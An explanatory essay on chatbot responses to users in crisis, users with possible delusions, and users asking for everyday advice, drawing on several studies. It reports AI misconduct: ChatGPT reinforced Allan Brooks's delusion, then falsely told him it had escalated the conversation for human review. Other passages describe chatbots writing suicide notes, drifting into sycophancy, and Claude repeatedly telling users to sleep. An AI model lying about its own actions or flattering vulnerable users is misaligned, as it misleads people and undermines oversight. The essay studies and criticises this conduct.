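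We should be a little careful with this standard, because it comes from conversations between people. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested which kind of continued engagement leads chatbot users to seek help.

Their simulated user was also much simpler than a real one. It sent the same ten lines in order, while people who decline help usually explain themselves, soften or change their minds. A language model did most of the coding, which the researchers checked against one person's ratings of 100 replies. They ran the chatbots through developer access without a system prompt, so users of the consumer apps may get different replies.

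### When the danger is in the task

Transluce used more lifelike simulated users for the evaluation it published in August 2026. It simulated 157 people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and made many of them difficult. They held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges then scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Clinicians already understand how seven of these behaviours affect people in crisis. The other seven are less clear-cut, and Transluce identified them during the work.

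Axios' *Study* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns from them to make the simulated users more realistic. The companies therefore helped with a test of their own products. Transluce has published the transcripts and a template of its agreements with the companies, so outsiders can check its work.

Newer models did much better in obvious crises. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped users connect with other people significantly more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test those older models only through developer access, so they may have behaved differently in the apps people used at the time.

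This progress can be consistent with the finding that newer chatbots give up on referrals sooner. Transluce compared models released up to two years apart, over whole conversations, while Nepal and colleagues compared neighbouring versions, and only after the user had said no. Chatbots could easily have become better at offering help but worse at dealing with someone who doesn't want it.

The newer models' remaining failures mostly involve requests for practical help. Suppose the user in case A returns an hour later and asks for a short story in which a woman says goodbye to her family. Recent models will often write such a story even when details in the conversation suggest it is about the user's own suicide. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task".

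Many replies now combine help and harm by urging the user to seek support and then writing the farewell note they asked for. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to write the note without any such advice. But a test that only checked for a crisis line would give these replies full marks despite the note.

Refusing all fiction about suicide would be a mistake, because people write it for many reasons, including having survived an attempt or lost someone. Before starting a story, a chatbot could ask whether any of it is about the user. The question will sometimes bother a novelist, and because the chatbot can't check the answer, it will sometimes believe someone who is hiding how they feel. Still, asking gives a user who wants to talk an easy way to begin, unlike listing a crisis line at the end of the story.

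### What it is like to be sent elsewhere

Studies with simulated users can't show how it feels to receive a referral. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* collected accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and 79.2% were satisfied with it. One participant who wasn't, R52, was frustrated because "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". R52 went to sleep without calling one. Another participant, R49, described the chatbot as "a life-saving bridge" through a night when no one else was available, and felt able to ring their therapist in the morning.

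Such accounts show what can go right or wrong, but not how often it does. The researchers recruited people through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America and paid each of them $50. Only four had turned to the chatbot with active suicidal thoughts. People who had given up on chatbots were less likely to volunteer, and the survey could not include anyone who had died.

For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) conducted a survey about refusals with 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, all volunteers in the United States, and interviewed 16 of the participants. A refusal here means any reply that fails to engage with a request as the user expected, including one that steers the conversation elsewhere. Only 13 of the users had received a refusal themselves. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated a set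 of example refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint.

The interviews suggest that people's reactions depend heavily on their circumstances. One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. He lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another man felt "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor because he already knew he could. A woman was reluctant to use 988 because she feared a police visit and remembered the line checking her location.

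One of the professionals also worried that a crisis number on its own could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". She suggested asking whether the user would be more likely to try 988 or Crisis Text Line, to give them a choice. Another thought that sending people to human professionals was still the safest default, because no one can predict how someone in distress will take a chatbot's words.

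In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) argue that an abrupt refusal can itself harm the user. The user has confided in what seems to be an attentive listener, then suddenly receives a standard message triggered by a safety rule. This may leave the user ashamed or lonelier, and less willing to ask anyone for help. Ni and Yang compare the refusal to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which professional ethics forbids.

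Ni and Yang propose instead that the chatbot explain its limits before any crisis arises. If it then detects a risk, it would acknowledge the distress, explain in plain words which rule applies, and make clear that the limit comes from its own design and not from anything the user did. It would also offer two to four next steps to choose from. The argument is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis and have no new data beyond a few user reports. A long explanation of safety rules might also feel like a standard message to someone who only wanted to talk about their night.

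A chatbot can also withdraw without refusing anything. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, asked 43 therapists and trainees to play clients who revealed one more risk factor in each message, such as hopelessness or past self-injury. The therapists scored 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model invited the client to keep talking about the problem only 14% of the time, and less often as the risk factors added up. If the seventh message mentioned past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%. The model still expressed empathy and recommended outside help in almost every reply, so a test that checked only for those would have missed the change.

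Judd and colleagues tested one model and presented the risk factors in only five of 5,040 possible orders. Most of the chatbots in Nepal's study behaved differently. All but the three most persistent offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies after the user declined help. Withdrawal therefore seems to be a fault of some models, and users can't easily tell in advance which ones.

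*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) puts much of the blame on companies' fear of liability. It gives the example of a teenager who opens up for the first time, gets a standard helpline message, and may not try again. It argues that chatbots should ask directly about risk, stay engaged while making a referral, and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objects. It also suggests protecting developers from some legal claims if their products follow agreed guidelines. Some of its authors work for Microsoft, which would benefit from that protection, or for LivingWorks, which runs gatekeeper courses. These ties don't make the proposals wrong, but they are a reason to look for independent evidence.

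### What companies and the law require

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, has required companion chatbots since January 2026 to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Nepal and colleagues point out that current laws and testing frameworks do not specify what a chatbot should do if the user declines the referral. A chatbot can therefore comply with the California law in its first reply and drop the subject in its second, as several chatbots in their study did.

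Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited language models from providing mental health services, as Judd and colleagues note. Listing a crisis line at the end of a reply is unlikely to count as such a service, but a developer might worry that a long conversation about someone's reasons for living would. Lawmakers who want chatbots to do more than refer people to a crisis line may need to state what kinds of support they allow.

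OpenAI retrained its models before the Californian duty took effect and reported an improvement in October 2025, but it has since replaced those models, so that result is now mainly of historical interest. Under its rules at the time, the model was supposed to give crisis numbers to a user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and never quit the conversation. The default ChatGPT model in Nepal's study did both, but in every conversation it stopped recommending outside help before the tenth rejection.

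Anthropic supplements Claude's replies with a separate classifier that triggers a banner with local helplines on Claude's website. Responding to Transluce's findings, the company told Axios that it had invested heavily in such classifiers and in training based on expert advice. Nepal and colleagues tested the Claude models without the banner. On the website, a user who tells Claude that they don't want to call anyone may still see a helpline while Claude asks about their safety, so Claude's low persistence is less worrying there.

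This arrangement still leaves no one to ask what is stopping the user from calling, since a banner can't ask and Claude seldom did. It also depends on the product, because if a developer builds a companion app on Claude without adding its own banner, users depend entirely on what the model writes.

Transluce compared apps with developer versions, using special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its comparison suggests that banners are the main safety difference in other apps too. Nepal's results are therefore probably a fair guide to what models write in the apps, although Transluce did not test what happens after ten rejections.

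Courts may soon add their own requirements. OpenAI, Google and other companies face lawsuits over people who killed themselves after discussing suicide with AI systems, and Florida has sued OpenAI. These lawsuits give companies a strong reason to make sure a referral appears in the transcript. They may give companies less reason to have the chatbot ask a good question in its fifth reply, which is harder to write into a policy or show to a jury.

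### Do people follow the referral?

A simulated user can't call anyone, so neither Nepal nor Transluce could measure whether referrals lead people to get help. Research on other kinds of referral suggests that many people don't act on them. Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that when people search online about suicide and see information about a crisis line, only a minority call it. Many people who leave emergency care after a suicidal crisis do not attend their follow-up appointments. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* cites research that found helpline notices on search engines did little to get people to use helplines.

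None of the 53 people in that study reported contacting a helpline after talking to the chatbot, including those it had repeatedly told to do so. More than half had never tried a helpline. The researchers did not collect transcripts, so we can't tell how many of the 53 the chatbot had referred to one, and few of them were suicidal at the time. The study gives no sign that chatbot referrals often work, though some may.

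The same people were more willing to turn to someone they could choose. After the conversation, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, and 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. Some would surely have done so anyway, and the study had no comparison group to show how many. Still, the results are a reason for a chatbot not to treat a crisis line as the only place to send people. The paper recommends that it help the user choose a specific person and work out what to say to them.

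The reasons people gave for choosing a chatbot also help explain why a phone number alone so often fails. About a third feared that other people would judge them, and about a quarter did not want to be a burden. A phone number does not address either fear. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died. No one can know from a single case whether a different reply would have changed anything. But she already had the kind of people a referral would normally send someone to, so she may have needed more help telling them than finding them.

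Crisis lines can still be very useful to the people who contact them, and most of the suicidal callers researchers have interviewed thought the call had helped. Even a referral that few people follow may be worth making. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a one-sentence referral led one in fifty of them to contact someone, that would be about 24,000 people a week, and the others could ignore it.

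Companies are well placed to find the real figure. They can count how often users tap a helpline number, although a tap doesn't show that the user spoke to anyone. They could also run a randomized trial in which, when users decline help, the chatbot shows some of them the number again and asks others what makes it hard to call. The trial would not require turning callers away, since both groups would already have the number.

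## When should a chatbot challenge a belief that may be a delusion?

The user in case B has not mentioned dying, so a crisis line is not the obvious answer. The chatbot has to respond to the discovery, which it can praise, dispute or politely ignore. Psychiatrists and psychologists face a similar choice with patients who believe the neighbours are spying on them, or that they alone can save the world. Most try not to agree with the belief or argue against it.

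### How clinicians talk about delusions

DSM-5, the American handbook of psychiatric diagnoses, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", as Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Counterarguments are unlikely to change such a belief, and the person may stop confiding in whoever presents them. Agreeing with the belief keeps the person talking but gives them another reason to believe it.

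Clinicians usually acknowledge how a person feels before they examine the belief. Suppose a man believes that his neighbours listen to him through the wall. A therapist can tell him that this sounds frightening without confirming that it is happening. She then asks when he first noticed it, what convinced him, and whether anything has happened that doesn't fit. If he is willing, they agree on a test, such as noting for a week whether the neighbours ever mention something he said only at home. They decide beforehand what each result would mean, so that an unwelcome result is harder to dismiss.

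Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis is a course of such conversations, often 16 sessions or more. The therapist may aim to make the belief less distressing and disruptive, even if it never disappears. The average benefit is small. When Jauhar, McKenna and colleagues pooled the available trials in 2014, the therapy reduced symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations by 0.25 standard deviations. In trials whose assessors did not know who had received the therapy, the reduction was only 0.08, which could be due to chance.

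Xavier Amador, an American psychologist whose brother had schizophrenia, developed the LEAP method (listen, empathise, agree, partner) for relatives of people who don't believe they are ill. A mother whose son thinks his medicine is poison would listen without correcting him and acknowledge how frightening that must be. She would then look for a goal they share, such as keeping him out of hospital, and work on it with him. Amador advises relatives to withhold their opinion of the belief until the person asks for it, and then to admit that they could be wrong. The method borrows from motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. Researchers have run few controlled trials of LEAP, so there is less evidence for it than for cognitive therapy.

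Clinicians' practice is sensible, but the evidence for it is modest, and a chatbot couldn't copy all of it. A chatbot has to be readier to disagree than the relatives Amador advises. A mother can keep her opinion to herself because she will see her son again next week, but the user in case B wants to publish now. If the chatbot finds a mistake and drafts the announcement anyway, it misleads the user.

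How directly a chatbot should disagree depends partly on what the user hopes is true. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), an audit that used simulated vulnerable users, includes a model answer for someone horrified by their own intrusive thoughts. The answer challenges the fear by pointing out that a person who wanted to act on such thoughts probably wouldn't be horrified by them. That user would be relieved to be wrong, while the user in case B stands to lose weeks of work and perhaps a new sense of purpose.

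### What ChatGPT told Allan Brooks

Something much like case B happened to Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, in May 2025. Over about three weeks, he came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that the future of the world depended on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later analysed the transcripts, which contain more than a million words, with Brooks's permission.

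In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that ChatGPT told Brooks the world's fate was in his hands and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet. It treated signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to report his findings to the National Security Agency.

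Brooks had no psychiatric history. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report that he repeatedly asked ChatGPT for confirmation, including whether it was just hyping him up, and that it reassured him over fifty times that the discovery was real. Ars Technica (2026) reports that in the chat logs of Michael Lines, who sued OpenAI in July 2026, Lines similarly told ChatGPT he was worried he was being delusional, and it persisted.

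Both men had asked whether what they believed was real, so an honest answer would not have been intrusive, and the objection from paternalism is weak here. The two cases also make the definition of a delusion harder to apply. We can't tell how fixed Brooks's belief was in those weeks, because ChatGPT gave him reasons to hold it whenever he wavered.

OpenAI already had tools that could have caught this. In March 2025, it released classifiers, developed with the MIT Media Lab, for studying users' emotional well-being. Adler later ran some of them on the Brooks transcripts. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that, of ChatGPT's messages in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming the user's uniqueness. OpenAI had called the research a first step and had not committed to using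 the tools in practice.

These percentages would mean more if we knew how often the classifiers flag harmless conversations. A warm writing tutor, for example, might also score high for affirming a pupil's uniqueness. But the classifiers have a big advantage. They measure only the chatbot's behaviour, so a company could use them to make a chatbot less agreeable without deciding whether any user is ill.

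When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". A few hours later it assured him that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review. None of this was true, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

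Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. When he protested that he was reporting serious psychological harm, he received a generic message about chatbots' mistakes. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks is now suing OpenAI, claiming that the episode destroyed his reputation.

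The false promise was arguably as dangerous as the flattery, because someone who believes a chatbot has alerted a human may stop looking for human help. A chatbot that voices concern should therefore be exact about what it can do. If it can't contact anyone, it should say so and help the user contact someone themselves.

### How these conversations develop

Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, 391,562 messages in all. They used a language model to label the messages with 28 categories, and its labels matched the researchers' about as well as the researchers' labels matched one another's. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. One user moved from supposed discoveries in mathematics and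 physics to founding a church, and wrote at length in the voice of a prophet.

After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average for more than twice as long as they otherwise would have, according to Stanford's summary of the study. They also tended to continue for longer after the chatbot ascribed grand significance to something. Such messages may keep people talking, or they may be more common when people are already absorbed in the conversation. The study can't establish how common any of this is among ordinary users, because the researchers kept only logs that showed delusions.

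Dohnány and colleagues suggest a mechanism in which a chatbot's tendency to agree and the user's own biases strengthen each other, while the user grows closer to the chatbot and further from other people. Their computer simulations show that this loop can work in principle, but not how often it explains real cases.

In long conversations, chatbots can also have difficulty recognising that what they are saying has become absurd and correcting course, according to Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic (Longreads, *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens*, 2025). This is a reason to test a grand claim when the user first makes it. By the third week, the conversation contains hundreds of the chatbot's own approving messages, which shape what it writes next.

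Companies can reduce this problem. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm, and found that the August 2025 version got worse as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed fairly stable. In Transluce's simulations, newer models also reinforced delusions far less than models from Brooks's time.

Most tests are still short. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues point out in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, while many tests of longer conversations stop after five turns. The researchers, several of whom treat psychosis, want developers to study whole conversations and ask users afterwards how certain they feel about the belief, whether they would still consider evidence against it, and how they slept.

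Morrin and colleagues describe a test called Psychosis-bench, which follows each chatbot through 12-turn scenarios and scores whether it grounds the user in reality or perpetuates or amplifies a delusion, whether it refuses harmful requests, and how often it offers help. A chatbot that bluntly told every user they were ill, refused to continue and recommended a psychiatrist could score very well on all three measures. The scores would not show whether the user then left for a more flattering chatbot. Morrin and colleagues also share Ni and Yang's worry that an abrupt refusal can do harm.

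### Anthropic's long-conversation reminder

In 2025, Anthropic tried to address drift by repeating its instructions. Its *System prompts* told Claude that it might forget its instructions over a long conversation, and that Anthropic might therefore add reminders to the end of the user's message. Claude was to follow them if they were relevant and otherwise carry on as normal.

Users found the reminder and posted its text. Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes passages that match wording in the system prompt Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.1, so we can be fairly confident that they are genuine. Claude was told to stop opening its replies with praise and to evaluate users' theories critically. If it noticed signs of mania, psychosis or "loss of attachment with reality", it was to avoid reinforcing the beliefs and share its concerns "explicitly and openly without either sugar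 coating them or being infantilizing". The published prompt also included an instruction to watch for growing detachment even in conversations that began harmlessly.

Almost every line of this reminder would have helped Brooks. But many people have long conversations with Claude because they are writing a novel or working through a hard problem, and some of them felt accused. Fitzgerald complains that users could read the reminder in Claude's displayed reasoning as it took effect. They watched a friendly collaborator being told to look for flaws in their thinking and symptoms in their behaviour. He compares it to overhearing a restaurant manager tell the waiter to be suspicious of a customer who has stayed too long.

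A general rule isn't supposed to single anyone out, but Claude applied this one to one person at a time, often in the middle of something that mattered to them. Its tone also changed when the user was doing nothing different, so someone it had encouraged for three hours could reasonably wonder what they had done wrong.

Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders* gives the account of Mary Vale, a user who has a close relationship with an AI persona. She was in a vulnerable state at three in the morning when Claude broke character, treated the persona as a possible delusion and suggested professional help. The next morning, she says, Claude accepted her explanation of the relationship. Her account alone can't settle whether this was a false alarm or a fair concern that Claude dropped because she argued well.

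Fitzgerald's article is an opinion piece, and neither account shows how many users minded. His main remedy, making safety mechanisms invisible, is also doubtful because it would spare users the insult by hiding the monitoring from them. He also wants users to be clearly informed and asked for consent before the chatbot's behaviour changes, which is a better idea but hard to combine with invisible mechanisms.

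Anthropic softened its published instructions within months. The November 2025 prompt, included in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), no longer mentions sugar-coating or escalating detachment from reality. Anthropic instead asked for "a consistent approach of care" and added the rule that reasonable disagreement is not a loss of contact with reality. Without that rule, Claude could take a user's defense of an idea it had criticized as evidence of delusion.

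The reminder still exists. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, describes it only as helping Claude keep its instructions, and does not reproduce the text. Codependent AI reports that Anthropic toned it down after users petitioned against it. The November prompt also now lets Claude validate a person's emotions without validating false beliefs, which is closer to clinical practice.

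Two of the current instructions are harder to defend in case B. Anthropic asks Claude not to recount or audit the conversation or its own earlier behaviour when it raises concerns about someone's mental health. But if Claude has praised the discovery for weeks and then turns doubtful, the user has no reason to trust the new opinion over the old one. It would help if Claude said, "I was too quick to agree with you earlier," and left it at that, since a long list of what went wrong would feel like a trial.

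If Claude suspects a mental health crisis, it should also express its concern directly instead of asking "safety assessment questions." Avoiding a formal checklist makes some sense, but a strict reading of this rule could stop Claude from asking how the user has been sleeping, which may be the most useful thing to find out.

### Unusual is not delusional

A chatbot in case B has to judge both whether the discovery is real and whether the user is well. These questions are easy to confuse, but most people with a wrong proof are well, and a manic person can have a correct one.

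A grand claim used to be a reasonable warning sign. If someone without a research post announced in 2024 that they and a chatbot had solved a famous mathematical problem, a sceptic could safely assume an error. In 2026, however, people working with AI solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so someone who says they have solved an open problem with a chatbot is now sometimes both sane and right.

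Such a claim is probably still false most of the time, because the same tools make it easy to produce a long, fluent and wrong proof. The right response is to check the proof. If the author writes it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, nobody has to judge the author's state of mind. The chatbot in case B can go through the argument, name the first step that fails, or help the user write the key claim in Lean. If it has already praised the work at length, the check should take place in a new conversation or use a different model.

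Checking also shows how the user holds the belief. Someone who responds to an error by trying to repair the proof is still doing mathematics, even if they are stubborn about it. It is more worrying if they treat every objection as further evidence, for instance by saying that the experts are hiding the truth. Even then the chatbot should be careful, since many healthy people defend their ideas badly. In experiments, chatbots have reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which suggests that evidence can change some strongly held beliefs, but those participants were not in the middle of a psychotic episode.

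Many beliefs can't be checked this way. A mathematician could check the claims in Brooks's formula, but no calculation could have tested whether his future self was sending him signals. In such cases, the chatbot can do what the therapist did with the man and his neighbours, and ask what convinced the user and what they would expect to see if the belief were false. It should not treat an ordinary religious belief as a symptom just because it can't be checked.

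The user's health is a separate matter, and sleep is the best place to start. The psychiatrist Keith Sakata told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that psychosis can follow sleep deprivation, drug use, trauma or fever, as well as a condition like schizophrenia. Lost sleep can also be a symptom. People in a manic episode often feel rested after very little sleep, whereas someone with ordinary insomnia feels dreadful, so it helps to ask whether the user is tired.

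Isolation is another sign. Morrin and colleagues list withdrawal from other people and a growing focus on the chatbot, along with disrupted sleep and compulsive use, as harms that can occur even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. These harms can also precede a more serious breakdown. The chatbot can ask who else has seen the work. "My old professor has it" is a more reassuring answer than "nobody else would understand."

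Urgency matters because it leads a user to act on a belief. A true theorem will still be true next week, so a user who feels they must announce it tonight needs another reason to hurry. They may have one, such as a rival about to publish.

Each sign is weak evidence by itself, since mathematicians close to a result lose sleep, avoid their friends and rush to publish. Morrin and colleagues also warn that nobody can reliably read a mental state from a transcript, because two people can write similar things in very different conditions, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. But the chatbot doesn't need a diagnosis to suggest a night's sleep, a second reader and a short delay before publishing, which are good advice if the user is unwell and nearly as good if the user has a real result.

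### Three replies to case B

Suppose that on Wednesday the user writes, "I've slept maybe three hours since Sunday and I've never felt clearer. Help me write the announcement. It has to go out tonight." The chatbot has read the argument and found that it relies on a pattern the user has checked only for the first thousand numbers.

| Reply | What the chatbot could write |
|---|---|
| Confronting | "This is not a real discovery. Beliefs like yours are a symptom of mania. I can't help with the announcement. Please contact a mental health professional." |
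| Colluding | "You've seen what the experts missed, and the world needs to hear it. Here is a draft for the press, with a list of journalists who will be awake." |
| Middle | "You've put weeks into this, and I can see why you want people to know. I get stuck at one step: you've checked the pattern for a thousand numbers, but the proof needs it to hold for all of them. I'm also worried about how little you've slept, and I'd call a doctor about that today, whether or not the proof works. Could the announcement wait until you've rested and someone in the field has looked at that step? I can help you write to them now." |

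The confronting reply may be right on every point, but the user can't see that because it doesn't identify an error. A chatbot could send the same reply to someone with a correct proof. The reply also includes a diagnosis that a chatbot can't make, and it leaves the user alone when they most need someone to slow them down.

ChatGPT in effect gave Brooks the colluding reply. A chatbot will also give this reply if it treats the announcement as an ordinary writing task and does the task well.

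In the middle reply, the chatbot acknowledges the user's excitement without agreeing that they have made a discovery. Its challenge is specific enough for the user to answer, and its concern about sleep applies whether or not the user is right about the mathematics. It also suggests a private letter instead of a public announcement, which still feels like progress. No one has tested whether this wording works better than the others on people in this state, so a company that adopted it should follow up with users who consent.

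What the chatbot does next should depend on the user's answer. If they send a repaired step, it should check the repair and tell them plainly whether it holds, while still encouraging them to sleep. If they reply that their wife is trying to sabotage the work and that there is no time for doctors, more mathematics is unlikely to help. The chatbot should tell them directly that it is worried, ask whether someone they trust could be with them tonight, and help them get in touch.

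If the user insists on the announcement, the chatbot's response should depend on signs other than the claim itself. A rested user with a grand claim and a flawed proof should get a draft that accurately describes the work as a proposed proof nobody has yet checked. A user who has barely slept since Sunday, has shown the work to no one and can't wait until morning may not be making a voluntary choice, and Brooks's account shows that a premature announcement can damage a person's reputation. In that case the chatbot can justify holding off on the public announcement until the user has slept. It should explain why and meanwhile keep helping with the letter.

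## Should a chatbot object to a user's ordinary choices and habits?

Most of the plans people bring to a chatbot put nobody in danger, such as leaving a job, texting an ex, ending a friendship or working through the night. The strongest argument for speaking up, that it could prevent a death, doesn't apply to these plans. But a chatbot that never objects ends up flattering people who came to it for advice.

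### How often Claude flatters people who want advice

Anthropic's April 2026 study of personal guidance looked at about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what they should do. Of these, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about money. An automatic grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

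By that standard, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships had the most sycophantic conversations, a little over 1,100 when calculated from the percentages. Claude sided against people it knew only from the user's account, and it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

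The figure for spirituality is harder to interpret. If a user asks whether to treat a dream as a message from their late father, a frank outsider might express doubt, while a respectful one might ask what the dream meant to the user. A grader that looks for pushback could count the respectful reply as flattery, so the 38% may include some replies that were only respectful.

Claude was also sycophantic more often when users pushed back, in 18% of those conversations compared with 9% of the others. Users pushed back most often about relationships. Giving way may sometimes be reasonable, because a user who objects may supply new facts. If the user in case C adds that the sister has borrowed money six times and never repaid it, the chatbot has a reason to reconsider. But it still has only the user's version, and Anthropic lists "a flood of one-sided detail" among the things that led Claude to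 flatter people.

To train its next models, Anthropic generated conversations about relationships that included this kind of pressure. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution. Anthropic then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which older models had already flattered the user. This is a hard test because Claude tries to stay consistent with what it appears to have said before. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and the rate fell in other areas too. Anthropic does not claim the new training caused the drop, because so much else had changed between the two models. It has since released newer models.

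In one example of the improvement, a user asked whether their text messages came across as anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This answer was frank and relied on what the user had said rather than on a guess.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

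In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used experiments to study what people do with a chatbot's advice, which transcripts can't show. They first measured how readily 11 models took the user's side, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

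In an example The Decoder picked out, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home from a park without bins. GPT-4o described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

The experiments involved 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed one of their own quarrels with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising. The table compares participants who got affirming replies with those who got disapproving ones.

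| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own past conflict, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest for people's own quarrels, which are the closest to case C. In these, willingness to make amends fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In their messages to the other person, half of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. Tone made no significant difference to either rating, so a company can't fix the problem by making its flattery sound more sober.

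Participants still preferred the flattering version. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and their own likelihood of returning 13% higher, so training a chatbot on such ratings would reward flattery.

One version affirmed the user and the other disapproved, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from affirmation making people stubborn and how much from disapproval making them contrite. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. In case C, then, if the chatbot writes the message to the sister without comment, the user may conclude that the chatbot agrees she deserves it.

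*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans, who discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. The neutral chatbot's replies came from a model, with the validating language removed. Topics included ending a friendship and neglecting sleep, which are close to cases C and D. People with the flattering chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent just as much time with others.

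In a separate study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or see that person's side less well, than one with the neutral chatbot did. The two teams asked different questions, so their results are hard to compare directly, but together they suggest that much of the difference Cheng measured may come from hearing an objection. That favours objecting when the user is in the wrong. The forum had judged that the people in Cheng's imagined conflicts were in the wrong, but nobody has made that judgment about the user in case C.

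Letting users switch on a coach may not solve the problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They mostly chose it because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than those who chose another style to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

### Telling people to go to bed

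Chatbots can also object too often. By May 2026, hundreds of people on Reddit had reported that Claude kept telling them to get some sleep (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, 2026). Claude told one user this three times in a night. It often told another, at about 8:30 a.m., to rest and continue in the morning. Some users found the remarks thoughtful and others annoying.

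Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called Claude's habit of telling users to go to sleep a "bit of a character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models. Freiberger's *Anthropic Explains Why AI Bot Claude Tells Users To Go To Sleep* reports that Claude also tells McAllister to sleep during the day, and that McAllister finds it "too coddling at times". Nobody has established the cause. The outside experts Quiroz-Gutierrez consulted suggested that Claude was repeating phrases from its training text, following hidden instructions, or wrapping up because the conversation had nearly reached its maximum length.

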